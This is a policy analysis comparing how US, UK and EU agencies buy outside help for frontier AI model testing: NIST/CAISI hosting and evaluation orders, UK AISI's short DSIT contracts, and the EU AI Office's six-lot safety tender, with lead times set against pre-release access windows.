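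Governments can still test an open-weight model late, unlike a closed model's unreleased version. How much the delay matters depends partly on what testers already know. UK AISI found V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks. Opus 4.5 was five months older, and both UK AISI and CAISI had tested it before its release, so the two governments already had some idea of what a model at this level could do.

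From April, anyone could run such a model privately and remove its safeguards, and developers cannot recall downloaded copies. A test a few days after release can warn defenders, but it comes too late to inform the decision about whether to publish the weights. The warning time is also shrinking. UK AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months between recent open-weight models and the closed frontier in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

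### What happened to the purchase

There is no public sign of the request for quotations or of an award. In late April, SamSearch, a site that tracks federal contracts, listed only one federal opportunity for AI model hosting, NIST's original search for companies. If NIST had issued a public request by its own 31 March deadline, the site would probably have listed that too.

This does not mean that NIST cancelled the purchase. It had asked companies which government-wide contracts they held, which suggests it was considering an order under one of them. An agency can send a request for such an order only to the contract holders, as NIST did when it bought cyber tests in 2025. NIST could also have postponed the purchase or met the need through an existing cloud account. If it was still waiting for a first order on 5 December, the full lead time had reached 284 days.

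In August, NIST ordered four Nvidia HGX B300 servers for $2.19 million, according to HigherGov. Each has more than enough memory for DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST placed the order through SEWP, a standing contract for computer equipment that NASA runs for the whole government, and received nine bids. However, HigherGov's entry does not mention CAISI or the hosting notice, and other parts of NIST also use such machines, so the purchase may be unrelated.

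The order also shows that buying machines instead of renting them can mean a long wait for delivery. It runs from 25 August to 29 October, and the end date is presumably the delivery deadline, which would give the supplier 65 days after NIST chose it. Once the servers are running, though, NIST can load a new model without asking a hosting company to support it.

### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

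In February, NIST wrote that CAISI needed hosting services "in order to deliver on this tasking", referring to the administration's instruction to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. However, CAISI's work on V4 Pro suggests that it did not strictly need a hosting contract to test open-weight models.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on Friday 24 April, and CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of the model on Friday 1 May. CAISI dates the evaluation to April, so it had at most five weekdays for testing, including the day of release. CAISI must therefore have had the model running within a few business days, which is how quickly NIST wanted a hosting company to do it.

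CAISI ran the model itself on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check the setup, it ran GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. NIST had asked hosting companies to have this kind of check in place.

CAISI produced a useful result despite the short schedule. It used nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not fully public, including PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI had built. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, close to GPT-5. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have selected them to make the model look weak.

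The cyber test was less complete. CAISI ran only a sample of the test's 285 challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the full score statistically. CAISI did not explain why. It may have been short of computing capacity, in which case the rapid scaling that NIST wanted would have helped, or it may have run out of time. None of the nine published benchmarks tests whether a model can help make a chemical or biological weapon.

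CAISI did not name its cloud provider or the contract it used. NIST could conceivably have placed a hosting order in the 39 days between the final replies and V4 Pro's release, since the defence median for a small order is 18 days, so this evaluation alone does not prove that CAISI managed without the new service. But CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in November 2025, and several DeepSeek models before that, so it must have had some way to run large open-weight models well before NIST published the notice.

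| Model | Release | CAISI's results | Days between | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Not known |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | CAISI, on cloud GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Not known; weights not yet public |

The drop from 36 days to seven probably exaggerates how much faster CAISI became. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking included the number of downloads a month after release, so CAISI could not have finished it much before early December, however quickly it ran the tests.

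A hosting contract might still have let CAISI test more models. In late June, NIST's AI news page had an evaluation of only one open-weight model from the notice period, V4 Pro. A joint report with UK AISI in July included results for GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June. CAISI does not appear to have published evaluations of the other four models, two of which came from American companies.

Hosting is only one possible reason for those gaps. CAISI may have tested models without publishing the results, or concentrated on the ones it expected to be strongest. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd raised the reported pause with two White House directors in a letter dated 30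 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A pause in June could explain why CAISI published nothing that month on the newest models, but it explains less well why the April models are missing, since CAISI had all of May to report on them.

UK AISI also tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without using their developers' services. Price was probably not much of an obstacle. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes), would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised rates. Its actual costs may have differed because it used other hosts.

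### When the weights come later

Hosting limited the tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, but a contract like the one NIST wanted might not have helped. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates, so UK AISI and CAISI had to test the model before they could download the weights.

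They ran only selected cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. As a result, they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They also had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network, which it completed in one of ten attempts. A hosting company could have supported fuller tests only if Moonshot had given it the weights early.

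Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 75% more than V4 Pro, so it needs even more hardware. Its licence also requires some companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so a hosting company might need permission to offer K3 even though the weights are public. V4 Pro's permissive MIT licence has no such condition. K3's licence exempts internal use, so CAISI could probably avoid this requirement by running the model itself on rented GPUs. The direct access that NIST added to its requirements in March would allow that.

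The developer's cooperation may also become more important for American tests. In August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its voluntary framework for pre-release cyber tests. For those tests, CAISI or another agency would need the developer to share the weights early or provide access to a hosted version. A hosting contract would be useful in the first case if the developer trusted the hosting company with unpublished weights.

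## The UK AI Security Institute's short contracts

UK AISI has bought most of its outside help by inviting bids from companies that had already joined a government list. In the four of these purchases with enough published dates, work started 12 to 56 days after the bid deadline. The contracts were also short. Three that began in late 2024 lasted 102 to 161 days, all ending on 31 March 2025. The institute later bought similar help while new models kept coming out.

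### What the institute bought

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, signs the institute's contracts and publishes the official notices. The table lists ten contracts in order of award. A dash means the notices give no date or value.

| Work and supplier | Route | Opened | Bids due | Award | Start | End | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
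| Cyber evaluation and safeguards (Pattern Labs) | Direct award | – | None | 15 Jan 2024 | 1 Feb 2024 | 25 Apr 2024 | £293,151 |
| Biology benchmarks (Deloitte) | Call-off | – | – | 2 Jul 2024 | – | – | £400,000 |
| Safeguards research (Faculty) | Call-off | – | 16 Sep 2024 | 16 Oct 2024 | 11 Nov 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | £298,630 |
| Evaluation sourcing fund (Smarter Society) | Call-off | – | 9 Oct 2024 | 21 Oct 2024 | 21 Oct 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | £2.3 million |
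| Strategic business partner (Capgemini) | Call-off | – | 12 Nov 2024 | 19 Dec 2024 | 19 Dec 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | £1.875 million |
| Chemistry and biology evaluations (Deloitte) | Open competition | 13 Aug 2024 | 13 Sep 2024 | 10 Feb 2025 | – | 12 months planned | £950,000 |
| Cyber and autonomy research partner (Rethink Priorities) | Call-off | – | – | 1 Jul 2025 | – | – | £5 million |
| Study participants (Prolific) | Call-off | – | – | 21 Aug 2025 | – | – | £5 million |
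| Infrastructure risks (RAND Europe) | Call-off | – | 5 Dec 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 6 Jul 2026 | £348,959 |
| Security support (Avella) | Direct award | 16 Jun 2026 | None | 22 Jun 2026 (notice) | – | – | – |

DSIT (2024) hired Faculty to map how attackers might get past the safeguards of selected closed models. Smarter Society ran a fund for buying evaluations from other organisations, and DSIT (2025) hoped it would "massively increase" the number of evaluations the institute had. Capgemini's job was to help the institute work with companies that could develop evaluations, and DSIT (2025) wanted a partner with "flexibility and pace". DSIT (2026) asked RAND Europe for ways to monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, and Avella supplied security and programme staff. These last two contracts in the table did not pay for model tests.

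Most of the call-offs have no opening date because DSIT could invite companies on the list directly. According to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the biology benchmarks needed no public notice of the opportunity. Outsiders therefore can't work out the full lead time for these purchases.

The table may also be missing contracts that are not yet public, since DSIT published the Smarter Society award 353 days after making it. It leaves out grants too, such as the AISI Challenge Fund, which was open to applications from March to August 2025 (DSIT, 2025).

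### Open competition

In an open competition, any company can answer a public notice. DSIT used this route for chemistry and biology evaluations, which it advertised in its *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), giving companies 31 days to bid. It took another 150 days to sign with Deloitte, although its *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records only three bids.

The law required only 40 days of that 181-day wait. Under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, the buyer had to allow at least 30 days for electronic bids. It then had to observe a standstill of at least 10 days between announcing the winner and signing, so that losing companies could challenge the decision. DSIT has not explained the other 141 days.

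DSIT had asked companies to keep their offers open for three months, until 13 December. It signed 59 days after that date, so Deloitte could have withdrawn or raised its price unless it had agreed to an extension.

NIST took almost exactly as long, 178 days from its solicitation for chemical and biological tests to the first recorded order. Its full lead time of at least 343 days also includes its published market research, while DSIT may have done similar planning in private.

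### Call-offs

Most of the institute's call-offs use RM6200, a standing contract for AI services that stays open to new suppliers (a "dynamic purchasing system"). The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tells buyers to filter the list of suppliers by what they need and invite every company that matches to bid. Each filtered list is valid for only two working days because other companies may join. The 2015 rules require buyers to allow at least 10 days for these bids but don't require a standstill.

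| Call-off | Bids due to award | Award to start | Length of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter Society | 12 days | 0 days | 161 days |
| RAND Europe | 14 days | 17 days | 182 days |
| Capgemini | 37 days | 0 days | 102 days |
| Faculty | 30 days | 26 days | 140 days |

Including the 10 days for bidding, these purchases took at least 22 to 66 days from invitation to start. That is similar to the 35 to 48 days that small orders typically take in the US Army, Navy and Air Force.

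An open list also gives a buyer more choice than NIST had for its cyber order, which was limited to three companies. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for the cyber and autonomy contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. But the list does not guarantee much competition, since the contract for study participants drew only two bids.

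RM6200 fits model testing awkwardly because the government designed it for buyers of products such as chatbots and medical imaging software. RAND Europe's order, for example, is listed under "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots", among other categories. DSIT commissioned a laboratory uplift study through a different list, RM6126, which covers research. It signed the £210,281 contract with Imperial College's consulting company in August 2024, according to DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024).

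### Direct awards and the Procurement Act

In early 2024, when the institute was only a few months old, DSIT made several direct awards, in which the buyer picks a company without a competition. Besides the Pattern Labs contract, DSIT paid FutureHouse £235,084 for biology evaluations in which models use tools (DSIT, 2024). DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) records a red-teaming contract with Turing Innovations, worth £160,750 after an increase. DSIT justified both awards by saying that, for technical reasons, only one company could do the work. The 2015 rules imposed no standstill on such awards, so DSIT could sign as soon as the two sides agreed.

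The Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, made direct awards slower. The buyer must first publish a transparency notice, which lets others consider its reasons, according to the official *Guidance on Direct Award* (2024). It then publishes a contract award notice, which usually starts a standstill. Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023*, a government guide, puts the standstill at at least eight working days, counting the day of the notice. The law firm Ashurst expects the standstill to apply to most direct awards.

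These are the usual minimum waits for purchases with electronic bids.

| Route | 2015 regulations | Procurement Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 30 days for bids, then a 10-day standstill | 25 days for bids, then 8 working days |
| Call-off from RM6200 | 10 days for bids | Does not apply; the list stays under the older rules |
| Direct award | None | Transparency notice, then 8 working days |

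Of the ten contracts in the first table, only Avella's falls under the Act. DSIT signed the chemistry and biology contract two weeks before the Act took effect. Later call-offs still follow the 2015 regulations because the government set up RM6200 under them. RAND Europe's order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), therefore allows changes only within those regulations. The older rules could apply to the institute's call-offs for some time. The government had planned to close RM6200 in November 2026, according to an update in another version of GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but has extended it to 23 February 2029.

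Avella's contract shows how quick a direct award can be even with the new steps. DSIT (2026) published the transparency notice on 16 June, the award notice on 22 June and the contract details on 6 July, 20 days after the first notice. If the usual standstill applied, DSIT could not have signed until 2 July, only four days before it published the contract details.

The same department, DSIT, has awarded a contract slightly faster outside the institute. On 7 January 2026 it published both notices for a new Centre for AI Measurement within 31 minutes. The transparency notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gave 19 January as the earliest signing date, and DSIT signed on 21 January. A direct award can therefore take as little as about 12 days from the first notice, which is still longer than the week UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

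Both examples probably make direct awards look easier than they would be in an emergency. Avella was already doing the work, and DSIT justified the award by the need for "immediate continuity". The measurement centre went to the National Physical Laboratory, a long-established public laboratory. If a new model had an unforeseen dangerous ability, DSIT might have to find a suitable company before the 12 days could begin.

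### Contracts that end on 31 March

The Faculty, Smarter Society and Capgemini contracts started on three different dates but all ended on the same day, the last of the British government's financial year. DSIT did not give a reason, but annual budgets are the most likely explanation, since departments can carry only some of their unspent money into the next year.

When a contract has a fixed end date, each day of delay in awarding or starting it leaves one day less for the work. DSIT chose Faculty on 16 October, but the contract started 26 days later, which left Faculty 140 days instead of 166. Capgemini lost a larger share of its time. Its bid was due 139 days before the end of the year, and DSIT took 37 of those days to choose a winner. That left 102 days for a contract worth £1.875 million, or about £18,000 a day.

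A March end date matters much less for contracts that start early in the financial year. In *International Resource* (2025), DSIT planned to pay Mila, a Canadian research institute, to staff the International AI Safety Report from 15 May 2025 to 31 March 2026. Mila's contract was to last more than ten months, about twice as long as Smarter Society's.

Some DSIT contracts run past the end of March. RAND Europe's ran for about three months on either side of that date, and the chemistry and biology contract was due to last 12 months, with a possible six-month extension. RM6200 allows contracts of up to four years, and the measurement centre's contract runs for all four from 1 April 2026, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement*. In the United States, NIST's cyber order took effect a month before the fiscal year ended and still ran for a full year. Short contracts are therefore a budgeting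 choice, not a requirement of procurement law.

### What it costs to buy again

The clearest repeat purchase is in chemistry and biology. In July 2024 DSIT signed the £400,000 contract with Deloitte for automated benchmarks of models' abilities in both subjects. Six weeks later it advertised the £950,000 contract, which Deloitte also won, partly to expand the institute's automated benchmarks. The two contracts overlapped only partly, because the second also covered human uplift studies and expert grading. If the first contract had been broad enough to cover the later work, the institute might have avoided the 181-day competition.

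There was a gap between DSIT's published contracts for evaluations from outside suppliers. The Smarter Society and Capgemini contracts ended on 31 March 2025, and DSIT signed with Rethink Priorities 92 days later, for cyber and autonomy evaluations only. OpenAI released o3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 during the gap. Testing may have continued, because the institute could still run the tests it already had and DSIT may have signed other contracts that it hasn't published. New tests were probably harder to get, though.

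DSIT could avoid such gaps by starting early, but with contracts this short it would be buying almost continuously. To replace a contract like Faculty's without a break, it would have to invite bids at least 66 days before the end, roughly halfway through, if the new purchase took as long as Faculty's did. An open competition lasting 181 days would have to begin 41 days before the first contract started.

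Each new contract also begins with setup work. RAND Europe's first deliverable was a final project schedule, due 25 days after the start. Those 25 days are 14% of a six-month contract but would be 2% of a three-year one. RAND Europe also had 30 days to write plans for keeping the work going in an emergency and for handing it over at the end. In its order form, DSIT calls the "short delivery timelines" a key risk.

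How much this affects testing depends on the work. A set of test questions remains useful after the company that wrote it leaves, provided the institute owns it, as it does everything RAND Europe delivers. Knowledge of how to attack particular models goes out of date faster. At the recent average of one flagship model every 26 days, about five would come out during a contract as long as Faculty's. If another company took over, it would have to learn the institute's methods while the next models were being released.

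### The case for short contracts

The institute's research needs can change within weeks. In January 2025, DSIT listed nine areas in which it might want research, including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, persuasion and criminology. Six weeks later, *AISI Industry Day* (2025), DSIT's invitation to suppliers, added alignment and methods of keeping AI systems under control. A three-year contract based on the January list could have committed money that the institute soon wanted for something else.

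A short contract also makes it easy to drop a poor supplier, because DSIT can let it end without having to prove that the company failed. If the work is good, DSIT can extend the contract. It did something similar with Pattern Labs when its *Amendment to Cyber, Safeguards and Advisory work FTS notice* (2024) raised the value by exactly half, from £195,434 to £293,151, and set a new end date. The notices don't show whether DSIT has ever let a contract lapse because of bad work.

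Better suppliers may also be available when a short contract ends. The two Deloitte contracts attracted four and three bids, while the cyber and autonomy contract attracted 18 in 2025. The 2025 contract was for different work and was worth much more, so this is only weak evidence that the market had grown. But few companies had much experience of testing frontier models in 2024, and a long contract signed then would have favoured the companies that had started first.

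But a longer contract can offer much of the same flexibility. RAND Europe's order form does not oblige DSIT to spend any of the budget, and a three-year contract could include the same term. NIST's chemical and biological agreements have similar flexibility through yearly options to extend. The main remaining advantage of a very short contract is that it ends automatically, even if nobody reviews the supplier.

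DSIT's contract with Prolific is closer to this approach. DSIT (2025) sought participants for about 20 human uplift studies, averaging 200 people each, and for 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000. The uplift studies alone would need about 4,000 participants for four hours each. Because one contract covers all these studies, the institute can start recruiting when a new model arrives instead of finding a recruitment company first.

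The department also considered a standing contract for the institute's research as a whole. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) describes a three-year agreement with several suppliers, worth an estimated £19.5 million. The department expected to open the competition on 1 May 2025 but does not appear to have done so. The Rethink Priorities and Prolific contracts, signed that summer for £10 million in total, may have met some of the need. For other work, the institute can still use RM6200, but each order requires a new competition among all the companies that match its requirements.

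## The EU AI Office's three-year safety tender

The European Commission sought six kinds of testing help through one competition and planned for three years of work, while the UK was buying help a few months at a time. The first winner to publicly announce its selection did so on 2 February 2026, 280 days after the first public notice and six months before the Commission's powers to evaluate frontier models took effect on 2 August 2026.

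### The six lots

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032) divides the work into six lots, which companies can bid for separately. Five lots are for particular risks, and the sixth is for the software that runs tests of agents.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consulting firm Technopolis Group won the lot on sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech, according to its announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The budgets in the table come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a guide for bidders on the forum LessWrong. A dash means the contractor's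 name does not appear to be public.

| Lot | Subject | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark |
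| 6 | Interface for testing agents | €1.08 million | – |

The budgets add up to €9.08 million, the same total that Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives for the advance notice. The later call for bids may have been slightly larger, since licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing, lists an estimated value of €9.33 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

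The Commission does not appear to have published an official award notice for the tender. Such a notice would normally name the other winners and give the dates the contracts were signed.

### From the notice to the first work

The Commission published its advance notice on 28 April 2025 and opened the call on 10 July. Bids were due at 16:00 on 25 August, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The release counts below use the same flagship table as before.

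| Stage | Dates | Days | Flagship releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 28 April to 10 July 2025 | 73 | 1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Bidding | 10 July to 25 August 2025 | 46 | 2 (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5) |
| Choosing, signing and announcing | 25 August 2025 to 2 February 2026 | 161 | 4 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2) |
| Whole period | | 280 | 7 |

Two more flagships, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, came out three days after FAR.AI's announcement.

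An announcement can come well after a contract is signed. Technopolis Group published its news on 6 February, but its project had formally begun with a meeting in January, before anyone had announced it. The Commission had presumably signed the contract by then, so the full lead time for the sociotechnical lot was at most 278 days, and possibly several weeks shorter. An award notice on TED, the EU's tender site, for an unrelated purchase funded by the same EU programme dates the choice of winner to 2 March 2026 and the contract to 31 March, 29 days later. A similar gap here would mean that the Commission had chosen Technopolis Group by the first days of January.

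EU law accounts for only a small part of the wait, about six weeks. The tender is an open competition (the "OP" in its number stands for "open procedure"), so the EU's Financial Regulation requires the Commission to accept bids for roughly a month. The Commission must then wait at least 10 days after the result before signing the contract. It gave bidders a week or two more than required, and the advance notice was optional.

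Most of the remaining time fell after the bid deadline. The Commission has not explained why this stage took so long, but its officials had to compare bids in six fields. DSIT took 150 days over the same stage of its chemistry and biology contract, with only three bids to read, so the Commission was not unusually slow.

The American, British and European purchases took about equally long after the call for bids. The Commission took between 175 and 205 days from the call to the January meeting, close to DSIT's 181 days to a signature and NIST's 178 days to a first order. Anyone planning a similar competition should probably allow six months from the call.

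Organisations could use the 73 days of advance notice to find partners. The LessWrong guide advised groups with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner, and six organisations ended up sharing the work on Lot 1. Some potential bidders evidently started late, since the guide's writer, who worked for a company that supports bidders, arranged a webinar for finding partners on 18 August, one week before the deadline. The guide also warned that tenders like this usually went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork better than the subject. A shorter bidding period would have favoured those consultants further.

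### What has to be ready and what can wait

The five risk lots share a list of tasks, though the amount of each varies by lot. Most of these tasks are of little use in testing a particular model unless they are finished before it arrives.

The contractors begin by holding risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office. A risk model describes how a harm could come about, for example which steps of making a weapon are hardest and where a chatbot might help. The contractors use it to derive scenarios, as well as thresholds for the level of ability or risk that should prompt concern. Without a threshold, the AI Office could learn that an AI model had answered 60% of a test's questions correctly and still not know whether to act.

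The contractors then need tests that measure how close a model is to each threshold. Some will be existing public tests fitted into the new framework, and others will be new and private to the Commission. The contractors also write a standard procedure and a reporting template so that the AI Office can assess every model the same way.

For biology, SecureBio (2026) said it will supply tests it has already made, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and develop custom ones for threats that existing tests do not cover. It will also run human baselines, in which experts take the same test as the model. Existing tests could be ready quickly, while the custom tests and baselines will take longer because they need specialists' time.

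Lot 6 covers the interface for testing agents, which includes software, cloud computing support and methods for running complicated tests. UK AISI wrote its own framework for this, Inspect. The Commission avoided a second competition by buying the interface at the same time as the tests. But if the interface is late, contractors on the other lots may have agent tests that the AI Office cannot yet run on it.

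The AI Office can order red-teaming and human uplift studies as needed under the same contracts, without holding a new competition each time. The tender notice does not specify how quickly a contractor must respond. If the AI Office wanted results from a study with participants within the Code of Practice's 20 business days, the contractor would need people ready to start almost at once.

The budget will also limit these requests. DSIT paid Imperial College's consulting company £210,281, about €240,000, for a laboratory uplift study. At that price, Lot 1's budget would cover seven such studies and leave almost nothing for workshops, question sets or red-teaming. The AI Office will therefore have to reserve uplift studies for a few models that look particularly worrying, much as UK AISI planned to do with its tiers of tests.

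### A specification from 2025

Technopolis Group's project runs to the end of 2028, and FAR.AI also plans for three years. A 280-day lead time would have made one-year contracts hard to manage. To avoid a gap, the Commission would have had to publish the first notice for each new contract 85 days after the previous one began, before it had seen much of the contractor's work.

The three-year contracts let the same people test one model after another. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together keep to their average pace of one flagship every 26 days, they will release about 42 in that time.

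The disadvantage is that the Commission had to describe the work in 2025. When it published the advance notice, the strongest flagship model was o3, which scored 147.1 on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, when the contracts still had more than two years to run. By the end of 2028, the task list will be over three and a half years old.

This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the notice specifies kinds of risk and work rather than particular tests. The cyber lot could cover an attack method nobody had thought of in 2025, and the AI Office could use the on-demand services to examine it. The contractors must also brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of getting the best performance out of a model. These briefings should help officials notice when a test has become too easy or a scenario out of date, although replacing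 it would still require time and budget.

The public notice contains no separate procedure for changing the tasks. A danger outside all five risk lots would be harder to deal with, since EU rules allow only limited changes to a signed contract without a new competition. Moving money between lots could also be difficult when different organisations hold them. For example, if cyber risks grew much faster than the others, the Commission could not simply give the cyber contractor the €1.2 million meant for the manipulation lot.

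Lot 1's budget averages €600,000 a year, close to the yearly average that NIST's chemical and biological agreements allow. But NIST commits money one order at a time, while the Commission committed to a programme of work from the start, so its contractors can plan and hire for three years.

### The powers that began in August 2026

The AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, as Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) noted, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission can now request information on models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, request access to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or require it to restrict,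 withdraw or recall a model.

Because these powers include withdrawal and recall, the AI Office can test a model after its release and still act on the result. It therefore depends less on a short access window than CAISI does. A late test is still worse than an early one, since people may misuse the model in the meantime.

The contracts came in time for the legal date in August 2026. The sociotechnical work began 183 to 213 days before it, and FAR.AI announced its selection 181 days before. That should have been long enough to hold the first workshops and set up existing tests, but was probably too short for many new tests with expert baselines. At the pace of DualChem, which took 20 months, a test begun in January 2026 would be ready in September 2027. That estimate is pessimistic, but even a test that took half as long would have missed the August date.

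None of the contractors' deliverables appears to be public, so it is unclear how much was ready. The Commission could at least publish the reporting template without revealing any test questions.

The Commission could have started the tender earlier. When the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, officials knew their powers would begin in two years, but they did not publish the first notice until 270 days later. Starting at once might have given the contractors about nine more months for custom tests. However, the Commission finished the Code of Practice only in July 2025, the same month it opened the call, so contractors who started much sooner would have been building a risk framework before the Commission had settled the rules that framework was meant to support.

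The AI Office also ran some tests without the contractors. In July 2025, while the call was still open, the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported that the office was one of three members of an international network of testing bodies to run agent tests for the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise. The office has since built an AI safety unit of more than 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

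Faster contracting would not have helped the AI Office test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted release of April 2026. On 19 May the Commission was still in talks about access to the model (Newman, 2026, *EU engages 'closely' with frontier models on cyber risk, digital chief says*). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once its powers began in August (quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At least one of the tender's contractors had already been at work for months, but neither the contractors nor the AI Office's own staff could test the model without access.

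In July 2026 the Commission decided that it needed more testing capacity. It noted in its action plan that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Two of those involved in its own tender, FAR.AI and SecureBio, are American. The Commission plans a call for an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity, and expects it to be operational in 2027. The new capacity will overlap with the tender's €2 million cyber lot, but it is also meant to give developers a European option when the Code requires them to use outside evaluators. If this call takes as long as the 2025 tender, counting from the plan's publication on 7 July, the Commission will have a winner in mid-April 2027, after developers have released about 11 more flagship models.

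## Whether contracts, access or staff hold testing back

Most of the tests described so far did not need a purchase as slow as NIST's or the Commission's, so slow contracting may do less harm than the lead times suggest. An agency that needed such a purchase before every test would never test a model in time.

The table compares the main cases. For each, it counts the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between the first notice and the first funded work. A dash means no figure is public, or the flagship count starts too late to cover the period.

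| Case | Full lead time | Award duration | Flagships released meanwhile | Testers' time with unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, chemical and biological tests | At least 343 days | 1 year, extendable to 5 | At least 7 | Up to a week of testing |
| NIST, cyber tests | At least 213 days | 1 year | At least 7 | Up to a week of testing |
| NIST, model hosting | 126 days planned; no public award after 284 | – | 5 in the planned period, 12 by 5 December | Not needed for public weights |
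| DSIT, chemistry and biology competition | 181 days | 1 year | – | Under a week to at least 11 days |
| DSIT, four call-offs | At least 22 to 66 days, from the invitation | 102 to 182 days | About 1 to 3, at the average pace | Under a week to at least 11 days |
| DSIT, direct award to Avella | At most 20 days | – | 0 | Under a week to at least 11 days |
| Commission, safety tender | At most 278 days | About 3 years | 7 | – |
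| Scale's DualChem questions (not a purchase) | About 20 months, to publication | – | At least 20 | Up to a week of testing |

Only the direct award and the quickest call-offs took nearly as little time as testers get with a model. A long wait matters less if the contract lasts a long time. The one-year base period of NIST's chemical and biological agreements was barely longer than the wait for the first order. If NIST used every option to extend the agreements, the wait would be about a fifth of their full length. For the Commission's tender, the wait was about a quarter of the contract's length.

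### Buying after access begins

Suppose an agency starts a purchase on the day it first gets a model. The purchase can help before the release only if:

full lead time + production time < access window

Production time is how long the supplier needs to do the work after the order. Testers also need time to run the test, so the real requirement is a little stricter.

NIST took 114 days from its chemical and biological solicitation to signed agreements. This understates the full purchase time because it excludes planning and the first order. The table compares the 114 days with a 7-day window, slightly longer than UK AISI had to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with the 30-day maximum in the June 2026 executive order. The table's 18-day figure for placing an order is the defence median.

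| What the agency has when access begins | 7-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | Signs 107 days after the release | Signs 84 days after the release |
| Standing contract, 18-day order | Orders 11 days after the release | Has 12 days to get the test written and run it |
| Standing contract with fixed prices, 1-day order | Has 6 days | Has 29 days |
| Finished test suite | Has 7 days to run it | Has 30 days to run it |

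In the first row, even if the 114 days were cut in half, NIST would still sign 27 days after the end of the longer window. The standing contract helps much more, but only with work that a supplier can produce quickly. Twenty-nine days is enough for a chemist who can start on Monday, but probably not for a new set of questions with expert baselines.

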